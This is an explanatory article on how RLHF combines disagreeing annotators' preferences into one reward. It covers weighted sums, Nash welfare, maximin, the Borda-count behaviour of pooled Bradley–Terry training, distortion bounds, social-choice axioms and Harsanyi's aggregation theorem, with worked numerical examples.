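# Weighted sums or bargaining solutions: how to combine the preferences of many annotators into one reward

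## What does it mean to combine many annotators' preferences into one reward?

Preference aggregation is the step in training a language model that combines many people's judgements of its answers into a single score for the model to maximise. Companies that build chatbots hire annotators to read pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the annotators often disagree. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, but much of it comes from people wanting different things, such as longer or shorter answers, more or less caution, or different positions on political questions. If a model is to treat everyone alike, its training has to resolve these disagreements, so every training method contains a rule for doing so, even if nobody chose it.

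The main rules for combining preferences come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. The simplest is a weighted sum of utilities (numbers for how good a response is for each person), which the economist John Harsanyi argued for in 1955. Nash bargaining, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, multiplies people's gains over what each would have without an agreement. Maximin uses only the utility of whoever does worst. These rules can produce quite different models from the same data.

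### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe its steps for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start from a reference model, which they have already trained on large amounts of text and then on written examples of good answers.

Next, an annotator compares two responses to a prompt and picks one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers this second answer. Developers collect comparisons because most people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

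The comparisons then serve to train a reward model, typically a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend on the difference in their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

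Equal scores give each option an even chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

Last comes policy training. A policy, $\pi$, is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to solve

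$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Developers include this term because the reward model is an approximation, and training without the penalty would push the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, uses this formula to fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

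These formulas do not identify the annotator. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators firmly prefer one response and the other 20 just as firmly prefer its rival. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the first response about 1.39 higher, which corresponds to an 80% chance of it being chosen. The model would learn the same gap if all 100 annotators were hesitant and each picked the first response four times in five. It therefore treats disagreement between people as noise in one person's choices. For this reason, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that fitting one reward to people who disagree aggregates their preferences as well as producing a statistical estimate. An and Du (2026) extend the point to auctions and ranking systems in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. They argue that the loss function a system minimises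 acts as an aggregation rule, often one that nobody has examined as such.

### What a policy is worth to each group

A designer can choose the combining rule deliberately only if people's preferences stay separate until they are combined. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) record which party each comparison came from, learn a reward for each party, and then apply a welfare function, a rule that turns the parties' separate results into one number to maximise. A party can be a single person or a group of stakeholders. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) use "user types" because there is too little data to learn a reward for every individual.

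Call a set of annotators with the same utilities a group, and let its weight $w_g$ be its share of the population. The value of a policy to group $g$ is the utility that the group can expect from it:

$$V_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\,[u_g(x,y)]$$

These definitions take the utilities as known, although it is far from obvious that comparisons can supply them.

For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C. 80% of annotators value them at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and the other 20% value them at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. A is the majority's favourite but is close to worthless for the minority, whose favourite is C. The majority values B almost as much as A.

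Each policy gives a pair of values, one for each group. Always answering A gives (1.0, 0.1), always B gives (0.9, 0.4), and always C gives (0.5, 0.6). A policy may also randomise, which averages the values, so tossing a coin between A and C gives (0.75, 0.35). On a chart with one axis for each group, the pairs that some policy can reach fill the triangle with corners A, B and C. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that in longer decision problems with more parties, the value vectors that randomised policies can reach likewise form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid with no dents.

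The coin toss is a poor policy, since B is better for both groups. A policy is Pareto optimal when no other policy is better for one group and worse for none. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) treats this as a basic requirement for any method of combining several parties' rewards. The requirement seems uncontroversial, but it rules out little. In the example, A, B and C are all Pareto optimal, as are the mixtures of A with B and of B with C, which leaves two sides of the triangle to choose from. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) proves, for two parties, that a Pareto-optimal policy always maximises a weighted sum of their values for some choice of weights. B does so whenever the majority's weight lies between one third and three quarters. The majority's actual share is 80%, just above that range.

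### One family of welfare functions

Most of the rules under discussion belong to a single family, the weighted power means. For positive values and an exponent $p$ no greater than 1, welfare is

$$W_p(\pi) = \Big(\sum_g w_g\, V_g(\pi)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

At $p=1$ this is the weighted sum. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes $\prod_g V_g(\pi)^{w_g}$, which is weighted Nash welfare when each value is a gain over the disagreement point, the value the group would get without an agreement. As $p$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the smallest of the values, so maximising it is maximin. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) notes that the weights have no effect in this limit, so a group of 1% counts for as much as a group of 99%.

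Lowering the exponent makes low values matter more. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response has utility 2 for everybody, and another has utility 3 for half the people and 1 for the rest. The averages are equal, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them. The product is higher for the first response, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

Power means are convenient, and *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) also ties them to a set of axioms for welfare functions. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) name three axioms that help to single out this family: monotonicity (welfare never falls when somebody gains), symmetry (swapping two people's names changes nothing) and independence of scale. The axioms don't determine the exponent, which remains a moral or political choice.

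Here is the example again, with the disagreement point at zero for both groups and each rule's preferred response in bold.

| Response | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Weighted sum | Weighted Nash welfare | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | **0.82** | 0.631 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | **0.765** | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.519 | **0.5** |

The three rules pick three different responses. Moving from A to B lowers the majority's value by 0.1 and raises the minority's by 0.3. After weighting, the loss is 0.08 and the gain is 0.06, so the weighted sum picks A. Nash welfare depends on ratios, and the same move cuts the majority's value by a tenth but quadruples the minority's. Even with a weight of only 0.2 on the minority, welfare rises by about 21%, so Nash welfare picks B. Maximin picks C because the minority is still the worse-off group under B, and moving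 to C raises its value by 0.2, even though the move lowers the value for the other four fifths of people by 0.4.

Between these points the choice changes abruptly. Among the three responses, A wins for exponents from 1 down to about 0.8, B from there down to about −6.45, and C below that. B, the compromise, therefore wins over a wide range of exponents, while the weighted sum, at exponent 1, is close to the switch from A to B. Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in the exponent can lead to dramatically different policies. They propose computing a short list of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every exponent up to 1, and letting the decision-maker choose from it.

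The maximin column assumes that the policy always gives the same response. A policy that answers C five times in six and B otherwise has a value of about 0.567 to both groups, which beats C's minimum of 0.5. If the rule averages first and then takes the minimum of the groups' expected values, it selects the mixture. If it takes the minimum for each response and averages last, it selects C, since no single response has a minimum above 0.5. Kim and colleagues treat both orders as legitimate. They say averaging last suits cases where a single run matters most, and averaging first suits policies that run many times while rewards accumulate. A chatbot that answers similar questions millions of times seems closer to the second case, though a person who asks once gets only one answer. The weighted sum gives the same result in either order, and in this example Nash welfare selects B both ways.

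Real training also includes the penalty. If the reward is the weighted sum and the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, the trained policy answers A about 54% of the time and B about 44% with $\beta = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.01$, it answers A 88% of the time. The reward gap between A and B is only 0.02 in both cases, so a slight difference in how the rule scores two responses can greatly change how often users see each one.

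The weighted sum has a practical advantage at this stage. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) describes an earlier result that applies once developers have trained a separate policy for each reward. They can then obtain the best policy for the weighted sum by raising each policy's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplying them together and rescaling. Rules with other exponents have no such formula. Xiong and Singh break the harder problem into a series of weighted-sum problems, which makes these rules practical but still requires extra computation.

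### Why not give each user a different model?

Personalisation seems to avoid the problem by giving each group its own model. If the majority gets a model that answers A and the minority gets one that answers C, the values are 1.0 and 0.6, a point well outside the triangle that any single policy can reach. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) define a personalised model as one that learns from an individual user's feedback to fit that user's preferences, values or knowledge. No public chatbot did this at scale then, but they expected it soon. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) mentions the company's investment in personalisation and custom personalities. Personalisation is probably the right answer for tone, length or level of detail, and a voting rule is unlikely to do better there.

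It does not cover every case, though. A model often cannot tell which group a user belongs to, and Shirali and colleagues give this as a main reason for wanting one policy for a mixed population. A first-time chatbot user gets the default behavior. OpenAI, which surveyed about 1,000 people on how its models should behave, calls defaults "powerful" and concedes that no single default will satisfy everyone.

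The limits of personalisation need a common decision too. Kirk and colleagues worry that models fitted to each user will reinforce people's biases and divide societies further. They propose three tiers of control: restrictions set by national or international authorities, then the provider's own requirements, then the user's preferences within those limits. Users disagree about the first two tiers as much as about anything else, so the problem of combining their preferences returns when those tiers are set. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), which otherwise supports preserving disagreement, lists a model's constitution (the written principles that govern its behaviour), a shared safety policy and a public evaluation standard as things people must eventually agree on.

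Some outputs also affect people other than the user. The figures of 1.0 and 0.6 hold only if each group cares just about the answers it receives. If A is a slur against the minority, political persuasion, or help with something dangerous, the minority is worse off whenever anyone receives it, so the groups no longer get those values from separate models. OpenAI's survey had a similar problem, because participants judged individual prompts and may not have considered wider effects such as political persuasion targeted at scale.

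In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) compare the choice between one AI system and several to friends choosing a restaurant. If the friends disagree badly enough, they can split up and eat in different places. But the US federal government may want one system whose decisions affect all its citizens, and Conitzer and colleagues liken adopting two to splitting the country. Systems built for different groups may also have to interact, and could come into conflict over the goals that led people to build them separately.

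## What does ordinary training on pooled comparisons compute?

Developers rarely choose one of these welfare functions. They usually fit a pooled reward model, a single model trained on everyone's comparisons with no record of who made them. Such a model generally does not learn even the weighted sum, that is, the average utility of each response.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B by 2 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer B to A by 5 units. (These are not the A and B of the earlier example.) B is better on average by 0.8 units, since 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone in the majority picks A 88.1% of the time and someone in the minority picks it 0.7% of the time, so the share of comparisons that favour A is

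$$0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.007 \approx 0.531$$

A reward model fitted to these choices scores A about 0.12 higher than B. Collecting more comparisons would only measure the 53% more precisely.

The cause is the shape of the logistic curve, which flattens at both ends. Strengthening a preference from 2 units to 3 raises the chance of picking the favourite from 88% to 95%, but going from 5 to 6 raises that chance only from 99.3% to 99.8%. The minority already picks B almost every time, so a stronger preference would barely change its choices. Even if its members preferred B by 50 units, annotators would still pick A in 52.8% of comparisons.

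*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) derives a more general version of this effect. It assumes that utilities are linear in features of the responses and that the feature differences between compared responses are normally distributed. Pooled training then recovers the direction of a weighted average of people's utilities, with each person weighted by the variance of their choices. Hesitant people therefore get the most weight, and people who would almost always make the same choice on a given pair get almost none.

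Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, although the few who need it lose far more than the others gain. Giving strong preferences less weight can also be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn.

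### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove what pooled training does compute. It ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting score in which a candidate earns points for every rival that a voter places below it. For a set of $m$ responses, the version they use is

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

where $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of comparisons that $a$ wins against $b$, and a response counts as tying with itself. It is the response's average win rate.

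The proof rests on a property of the Bradley–Terry fit. At the best-fitting scores, every response satisfies

$$\sum_b \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}} = \sum_b P(a \succ b)$$

so the wins that the model predicts for a response add up to the wins in the data. The left side is larger for whichever response has the higher score, so the scores must come out in the same order as the average win rates. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can give each response any score. It also allows for a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the order unchanged.

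In the three-response example from the previous section, suppose annotators always pick the response they value more. A then beats both rivals 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, giving Borda counts of 0.7 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C. Pooled training therefore picks A, as the weighted sum does. If the minority's utility for B rises from 0.4 to 0.55, the weighted sum switches to B, which scores 0.83 against 0.82 for A. No annotator's ranking has changed, so the Borda counts stay the same and pooled training still picks A.

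Under Borda count, the order of two responses also depends on which other responses were in the comparisons. Suppose we add to the 60/40 case a response D that everybody values 1 unit less than B. A beats D in 57.9% of comparisons and B beats D in 73.1%, so the Borda counts are 0.537 for A and 0.567 for B, and the pooled model now ranks B above A. This happens to agree with average utility, but the order changed without anybody changing their view of A or B.

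Shirali and colleagues show that DPO, which skips the separate reward model, has the same weakness. Even with unlimited data, the order it learns depends on how often developers sample each response for comparison. The researchers estimated utilities for groups of respondents from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. In 306 of the questions, changing the sampling frequencies could change the Borda ranking of the options, and in 136 it could change the winner. For half of those 306, a modest shift of less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. The utilities come from a statistical model of survey answers, so these figures are only a rough guide to chatbot data.

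The resulting bias does not always favour a majority. In another of their examples, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average utility, but medium summaries have the highest Borda count because they narrowly beat each of the others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training ranks responses by average utility when people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each, with a mild condition on its shape. Random noise in judgement might meet these conditions, but disagreement along political or economic lines would not, because opinions of a divisive response vary far more than opinions of a bland one. They also show that pooled training can put some pair in the wrong order even when,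 in every pair, most comparisons favour the response with the higher average utility.

### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss in average utility with a ratio called distortion. It is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 would mean that training always reaches the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 3 means that in the worst case it reaches only a third of it.

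The annotators' utilities lie between 0 and 1. The Bradley–Terry formula multiplies the difference between two utilities by a number $s$, and a larger $s$ makes choices more sensitive to that difference. If annotators choose their least-liked response over their favourite 1% of the time, $s$ is about 4.6.

They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, a method proposed by Rémi Munos and colleagues. It sets up a game, without training a reward model, in which two players each choose a policy and try to produce the response that annotators would prefer to the other's. The trained policy is an equilibrium strategy of this game, so on average annotators prefer its responses to those of any other permitted policy at least half the time. "Nash" refers to this equilibrium, not to Nash bargaining. The game has no disagreement point, and it does not multiply gains or track each group's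 utility separately.

For large $s$, the bounds on distortion are roughly as follows.

| Method | No limit on distance from the reference model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between $s$ and $s^2/4$ | At least exponential in $s$ |
| Nash learning from human feedback | $s/2$ | $s/2$ |

The exact figure for Nash learning is $\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$, which is about 2.34 at $s = 4.6$. Without a limit on distance, the upper bound for RLHF is the square of this, about 5.5. No method can guarantee less than the Nash learning figure when each person supplies a single comparison. The proof uses a small minority that cares intensely about one response and a majority that mildly prefers all the others. The groups are sized so that every pair splits evenly, so the data look the same whichever response the minority cares about.

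RLHF does much worse under a limit on distance from the reference model, which has the same effect as the KL penalty in ordinary training. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses. The majority loves the first, slightly likes the second and gets nothing from the third, which only a tiny minority loves. Most comparisons are between the first response and one of the other two. The majority almost always picks the first, so the minority's few votes are enough to give the third response a higher score than the second. Suppose the reference model almost never produces the first response. The limit then prevents the trained model from producing it often, and training favors the third response over the second, even though almost nobody wants the third.

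This case needs a large mismatch between the responses that annotators compared and those that the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be without this mismatch. Developers come closer to that situation if they sample the responses for comparison from the model they are about to train. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF has no upper bound if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

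Nash learning has the better guarantee, but it does not maximise average utility either. In the 60/40 case, A wins 53% of comparisons, so the equilibrium policy always answers A. With each group's less-liked response set at 0 and its utilities divided by 5, A has an average utility of 0.24 and B has 0.40. B's average is 1.67 times A's, which is within the guarantee of 2.53 for $s = 5$.

### Majorities and unanimous preferences

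Besides measuring average utility, we can check whether pooled training satisfies the kind of axioms that social choice theorists use to test voting rules. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality, applied to rankings, requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response scores higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores reproduce that ranking.

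Their setting, which they call linear social choice, describes each response by a list of features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and so is each annotator's utility, but with different weights. Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training fails both axioms in this setting, as does any method that minimises a loss of the usual convex shape. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out a wrong value in the proof, but the theorem still holds once it is corrected.

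Borda count produces the majority failure even without the linear restriction. In the 60/40 case with D added, majorities prefer A to B, A to D and B to D, yet the pooled model ranks B first. A is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other head to head. An and Du list the failure to select such winners among the known defects RLHF inherits from Borda count.

The Pareto failure is more surprising, because Borda count always respects a unanimous preference. The counterexample has six responses and two camps that agree about only one pair, and training puts that pair in the wrong order. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, offer an intuition. When annotators disagree, large score gaps on the disputed pairs increase the loss, so training keeps the feature weights small, as if their total size were limited. Pairs whose features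 differ greatly, or whose kind of difference is common in the data, have the most influence on how training divides that total among the features. Two nearly identical responses have little influence and can end up in the wrong order even when everybody agrees about them.

Training a real reward model adjusts its features as well as their weights, so the reward is not linear in fixed features. But a richer model does not by itself remove the problem. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights, Hollender and Kraiczy construct worst-case data, tailored to a model of a given size, on which Pareto optimality fails. With linear rewards, data that cover the possible feature differences evenly restore Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions, though majority consistency can still fail.

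It is less clear how often violations occur in practice. Nasipuri and colleagues developed a method that penalises a linear reward for violating either axiom and tested it on a dataset that records each annotator's choices. It produced 16% fewer violations than linear Bradley–Terry training, so some were avoidable, but most remained. Unanimity is also rare among large numbers of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think the Pareto axiom matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A violation would then give the higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more harmful.

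In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reply that RLHF works well despite these results because of how companies collect data. Labels are expensive, so usually only one person judges each pair. They prove that when each pair has exactly one judge, pooled training satisfies pairwise majority consistency and gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner if there is one. Pareto optimality still fails, because the recorded preferences may form a cycle.

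This defence is weaker than it first appears, because with one label per pair the "majority" is a single person, and the theorem concerns the winner in the recorded labels. Suppose 60% of the population prefers one of four responses to each of the other three. If a different, randomly chosen annotator judges each pair, that response has only a 0.6 cubed, or about 22%, chance of winning all three of its recorded comparisons. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once, which probably restores something like the averaging over annotators that the assumption removes.

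Both groups also propose repairs based on Copeland's rule, which ranks each response by how many other responses it beats in a majority vote. Xiao and colleagues replace the labels on each pair with a single majority label before training. The resulting reward satisfies both axioms if the reward model can assign any scores and every annotator has ranked all the responses. Ge and colleagues build a ranking from the top down. For each position, they consider the responses that a linear reward can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and choose the one with the highest Copeland score.

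Neither repair helps with average utility, and in the 60/40 case both move further away from it. A majority label treats A's 53% win the same as a 100% win, and any rule that satisfies pairwise majority consistency must rank A above B. A developer therefore cannot fix both complaints about pooled training and must decide which standard matters more.

### Recovering average utility

For developers who do want average utility, Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which keeps the pooled data but changes the training loss. Ordinary training fits the scores to the percentage of people who chose each response, while the sign estimator is trained only to give the higher score to the response most people chose. This recovers the order of average utilities if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, because the majority then always prefers the response with the higher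 average utility.

The sign estimator was tested on 200 simulated people, whom GPT-4o-mini played using the survey answers of real Americans. They judged pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Ordinary pooled training disagreed with their true average utility on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8%, even though the simulated preferences did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorted annotators into clusters using records of who had made each choice. But it gets the 60/40 case wrong. The majority's utility gap between A and B is 2.8 units from the average gap in one direction, and the minority's is 4.2 units in the other, so the preferences are not symmetric. Since 53% of comparisons favour A, the sign estimator also ranks A first.

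No better loss can fix this in general, because anonymous comparisons do not contain enough information to rank responses by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this, and Shirali and colleagues prove it for a broader class of choice models. Shirali and colleagues also show that pairs of judgements by the same person are enough for a partial correction to DPO, because they reveal how much preferences vary between people. In a small simulation with three user types, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise that was not the best on average, and the corrected version moved towards the responses with the highest average utility.

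With a label from every user type on every pair, an exact method exists, and it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. If each type chooses according to Bradley–Terry, the odds that a unanimous panel picks $a$ over $b$ are

$$\prod_g \frac{P_g(a \succ b)}{P_g(b \succ a)} = e^{\sum_g (u_g(a)-u_g(b))}$$

so the logarithm of the odds is the sum of the types' utility gaps. For the 60/40 case, imagine panels of three people from the majority and two from the minority. The sum is 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4, and dividing by five gives −0.8, exactly the average gap between A and B. When such a panel agrees, it picks B 98% of the time. But it agrees only about once in 590 tries, and the method throws away everything else. Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable: with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best one must ignore every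 pair with disagreement.

The researchers tried the unanimous-pairs method on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, with three simulated types who wanted long, short or medium-length text. The share of test pairs ranked in agreement with average utility rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. The experiment did not account for the data lost by discarding pairs on which the types disagree, because the researchers resampled the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed.

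Shirali and colleagues therefore suggest a less direct method that they consider more practical. Developers train a separate reward model for each type of annotator, average the models' scores, and use the averages to relabel the comparisons before ordinary training. This uses all the data, but developers must know each annotator's type and train several reward models.

When nobody recorded who made which comparison, developers can still look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each response. They used Anthropic data in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary pooled reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for one trained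 only on harmlessness judgements. Ranking answers by the low end of their range of scores cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This deliberately cautious rule marks down any answer that some annotators might strongly dislike, so it does not aim at average utility.

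## Why does Harsanyi's theorem lead to a weighted sum, and which premises can be denied?

Much of the criticism of pooled training assumes that average utility is the right target. The best-known argument for that target is a theorem in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Its premises together imply that a social ranking must add up people's utilities, each multiplied by a fixed weight, even though addition appears in none of them.

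### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about lotteries, which assign probabilities to a fixed list of outcomes. A policy is a lottery over responses. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) states the premises as follows.

1. Each person's ranking of the lotteries satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The social ranking, which orders the same lotteries by how good they are for everyone together, satisfies these axioms too.
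3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the social ranking treats them as equally good. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

The axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Completeness requires a verdict on every pair of lotteries, though the verdict may be a tie. Transitivity rules out cycles. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or bad that no small probability of them is acceptable as part of a trade. Independence, the most disputed axiom, requires that for any lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$ and any probability $\alpha$ above zero,

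$$p \succ q \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \;\succ\; \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r$$

Someone who prefers $p$ to $q$ should also prefer a coin toss between $p$ and $r$ to a coin toss between $q$ and $r$. The two tosses differ only if the coin lands on the side that yields $p$ or $q$, so $r$ should not affect the preference.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some assignment of utilities to outcomes. These utilities describe which gambles a person would accept. In the example with three responses, the majority's utilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 mean that it is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, since doubling all of a person's utilities or adding 7 to each leaves their preferences unchanged.

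### The proof

Harsanyi's proof was incomplete, and other economists later gave rigorous ones, but the central idea can be stated briefly. Let $S(\pi)$ be the social value of policy $\pi$, and $V_g(\pi)$ its value to group $g$.

First, $S$ depends only on the groups' values. If two policies have the same value for every group, every group is indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference they have the same social value. Therefore $S(\pi) = F(V_1(\pi), \dots, V_n(\pi))$ for some function $F$.

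Next, consider a policy that follows $\pi$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi'$ otherwise. Because everyone ranks lotteries by expected utility, its value to each group is the corresponding average of the two values. The social ranking also follows expected utility, so the same holds for $S$. Writing $v$ and $v'$ for the two lists of values, this means

$$F(\lambda v + (1-\lambda) v') = \lambda F(v) + (1-\lambda) F(v')$$

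Finally, this equation means that $F$ changes at a constant rate along the straight line between any two reachable points. With two groups, a graph of $F$ above the triangle of reachable values is therefore a flat, possibly tilted, surface. Such a surface has one slope for each group, and the slopes are the weights:

$$S(\pi) = c + \sum_g a_g V_g(\pi)$$

The weights are written $a_g$ here because nothing so far ties them to population shares.

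A response E worth 0.75 to the majority and 0.35 to the minority shows what the premises exclude. A coin toss between A and C has the same expected values, so both groups are indifferent between E and the toss. E's social value must then be halfway between those of A and C. Nash welfare violates this requirement because it scores A at 0.631 and C at 0.519, which average 0.575, but scores E at 0.644. A designer who scores each response and then averages the scores would rank E above the toss, although both groups are indifferent between them. A designer who averages each group's values before scoring would give the toss 0.644 as well, which is higher than the score of either A or C. This violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two options cannot be better than both.

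*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) extends the point to sums of transformed utilities, which include the power means. If the transformation is not linear, the individual and social scores cannot all be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Anyone who prefers Nash welfare or maximin must therefore deny one of Harsanyi's premises or hold that the rule's inputs are not von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

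### Which weights?

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. Suppose the social ranking gives A and B a value of 0 and C a value of 1. With only these three responses, no two policies give both groups the same values, so Pareto indifference holds automatically. The weights are then −3 for the majority and −1 for the minority. The social ranking places the coin toss between A and C, with a value of 0.5, above B, with a value of 0, although both groups prefer B.

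Strong Pareto requires that $p$ rank above $q$ if at least one person prefers $p$ and nobody prefers $q$. Epstein and Segal note that the weights can then all be positive. An intermediate condition requires only that $p$ rank at least as high as $q$ when everyone finds it at least as good, which allows weights of zero but not negative ones. Pitis keeps the weakest condition, Pareto indifference, so that the social ranking can go against a sociopath's wishes when everyone else is indifferent.

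The theorem does not determine how large the weights are. In the example, A, B and C each win under some choice of weights, so advocates of all three responses can accept the theorem. But they cannot choose new weights for each decision, because the same weights must apply to every lottery. Nash bargaining does not meet this requirement, and Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out that no social ranking satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can account for its choices.

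Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being each member of society. If the observer follows standard decision theory, they will choose whatever gives the highest average utility. The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment to argue for maximin, but Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that he got this result only by giving the people in it a highly unusual decision rule. Equal weights also mean little until people's utilities have a common unit. Peitler and Schlag add axioms that provide one by setting each person's worst alternative to 0 and best to 1.

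### Is a fair chance worth anything?

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used an example to argue against applying independence to social choices. A government has one indivisible good and two identical people, Alice and Bob, who both want it. It can give the good to Alice or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both a fair chance.

The axioms do not allow this. Alice and Bob have equal claims, so giving the good to Alice is exactly as good as giving it to Bob. By independence, we can replace "Alice gets it" with "Bob gets it" on one side of the coin without changing the value of the toss. Bob then gets the good whichever way the coin lands, so the original toss is exactly as good as giving it to Bob.

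Epstein and Segal quote the judge in the trial of Holmes, a seaman who had helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, both because lots put people with equal rights on an equal footing and because they guard against partiality. The second reason is consistent with Harsanyi's premises, since a utilitarian can favour lotteries as a guard against corrupt officials. The first conflicts with independence because it treats a fair chance as valuable in itself.

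A language model's policy can raise the same question when two equally large groups want opposite default answers and each loses the same amount when it gets the other's. A sum with equal weights gives the same score to a policy that always uses one group's default and a policy that picks between the two at random in each conversation. Randomising looks even more attractive here than in Diamond's case, because over millions of conversations each group would actually get its preferred answer about half the time.

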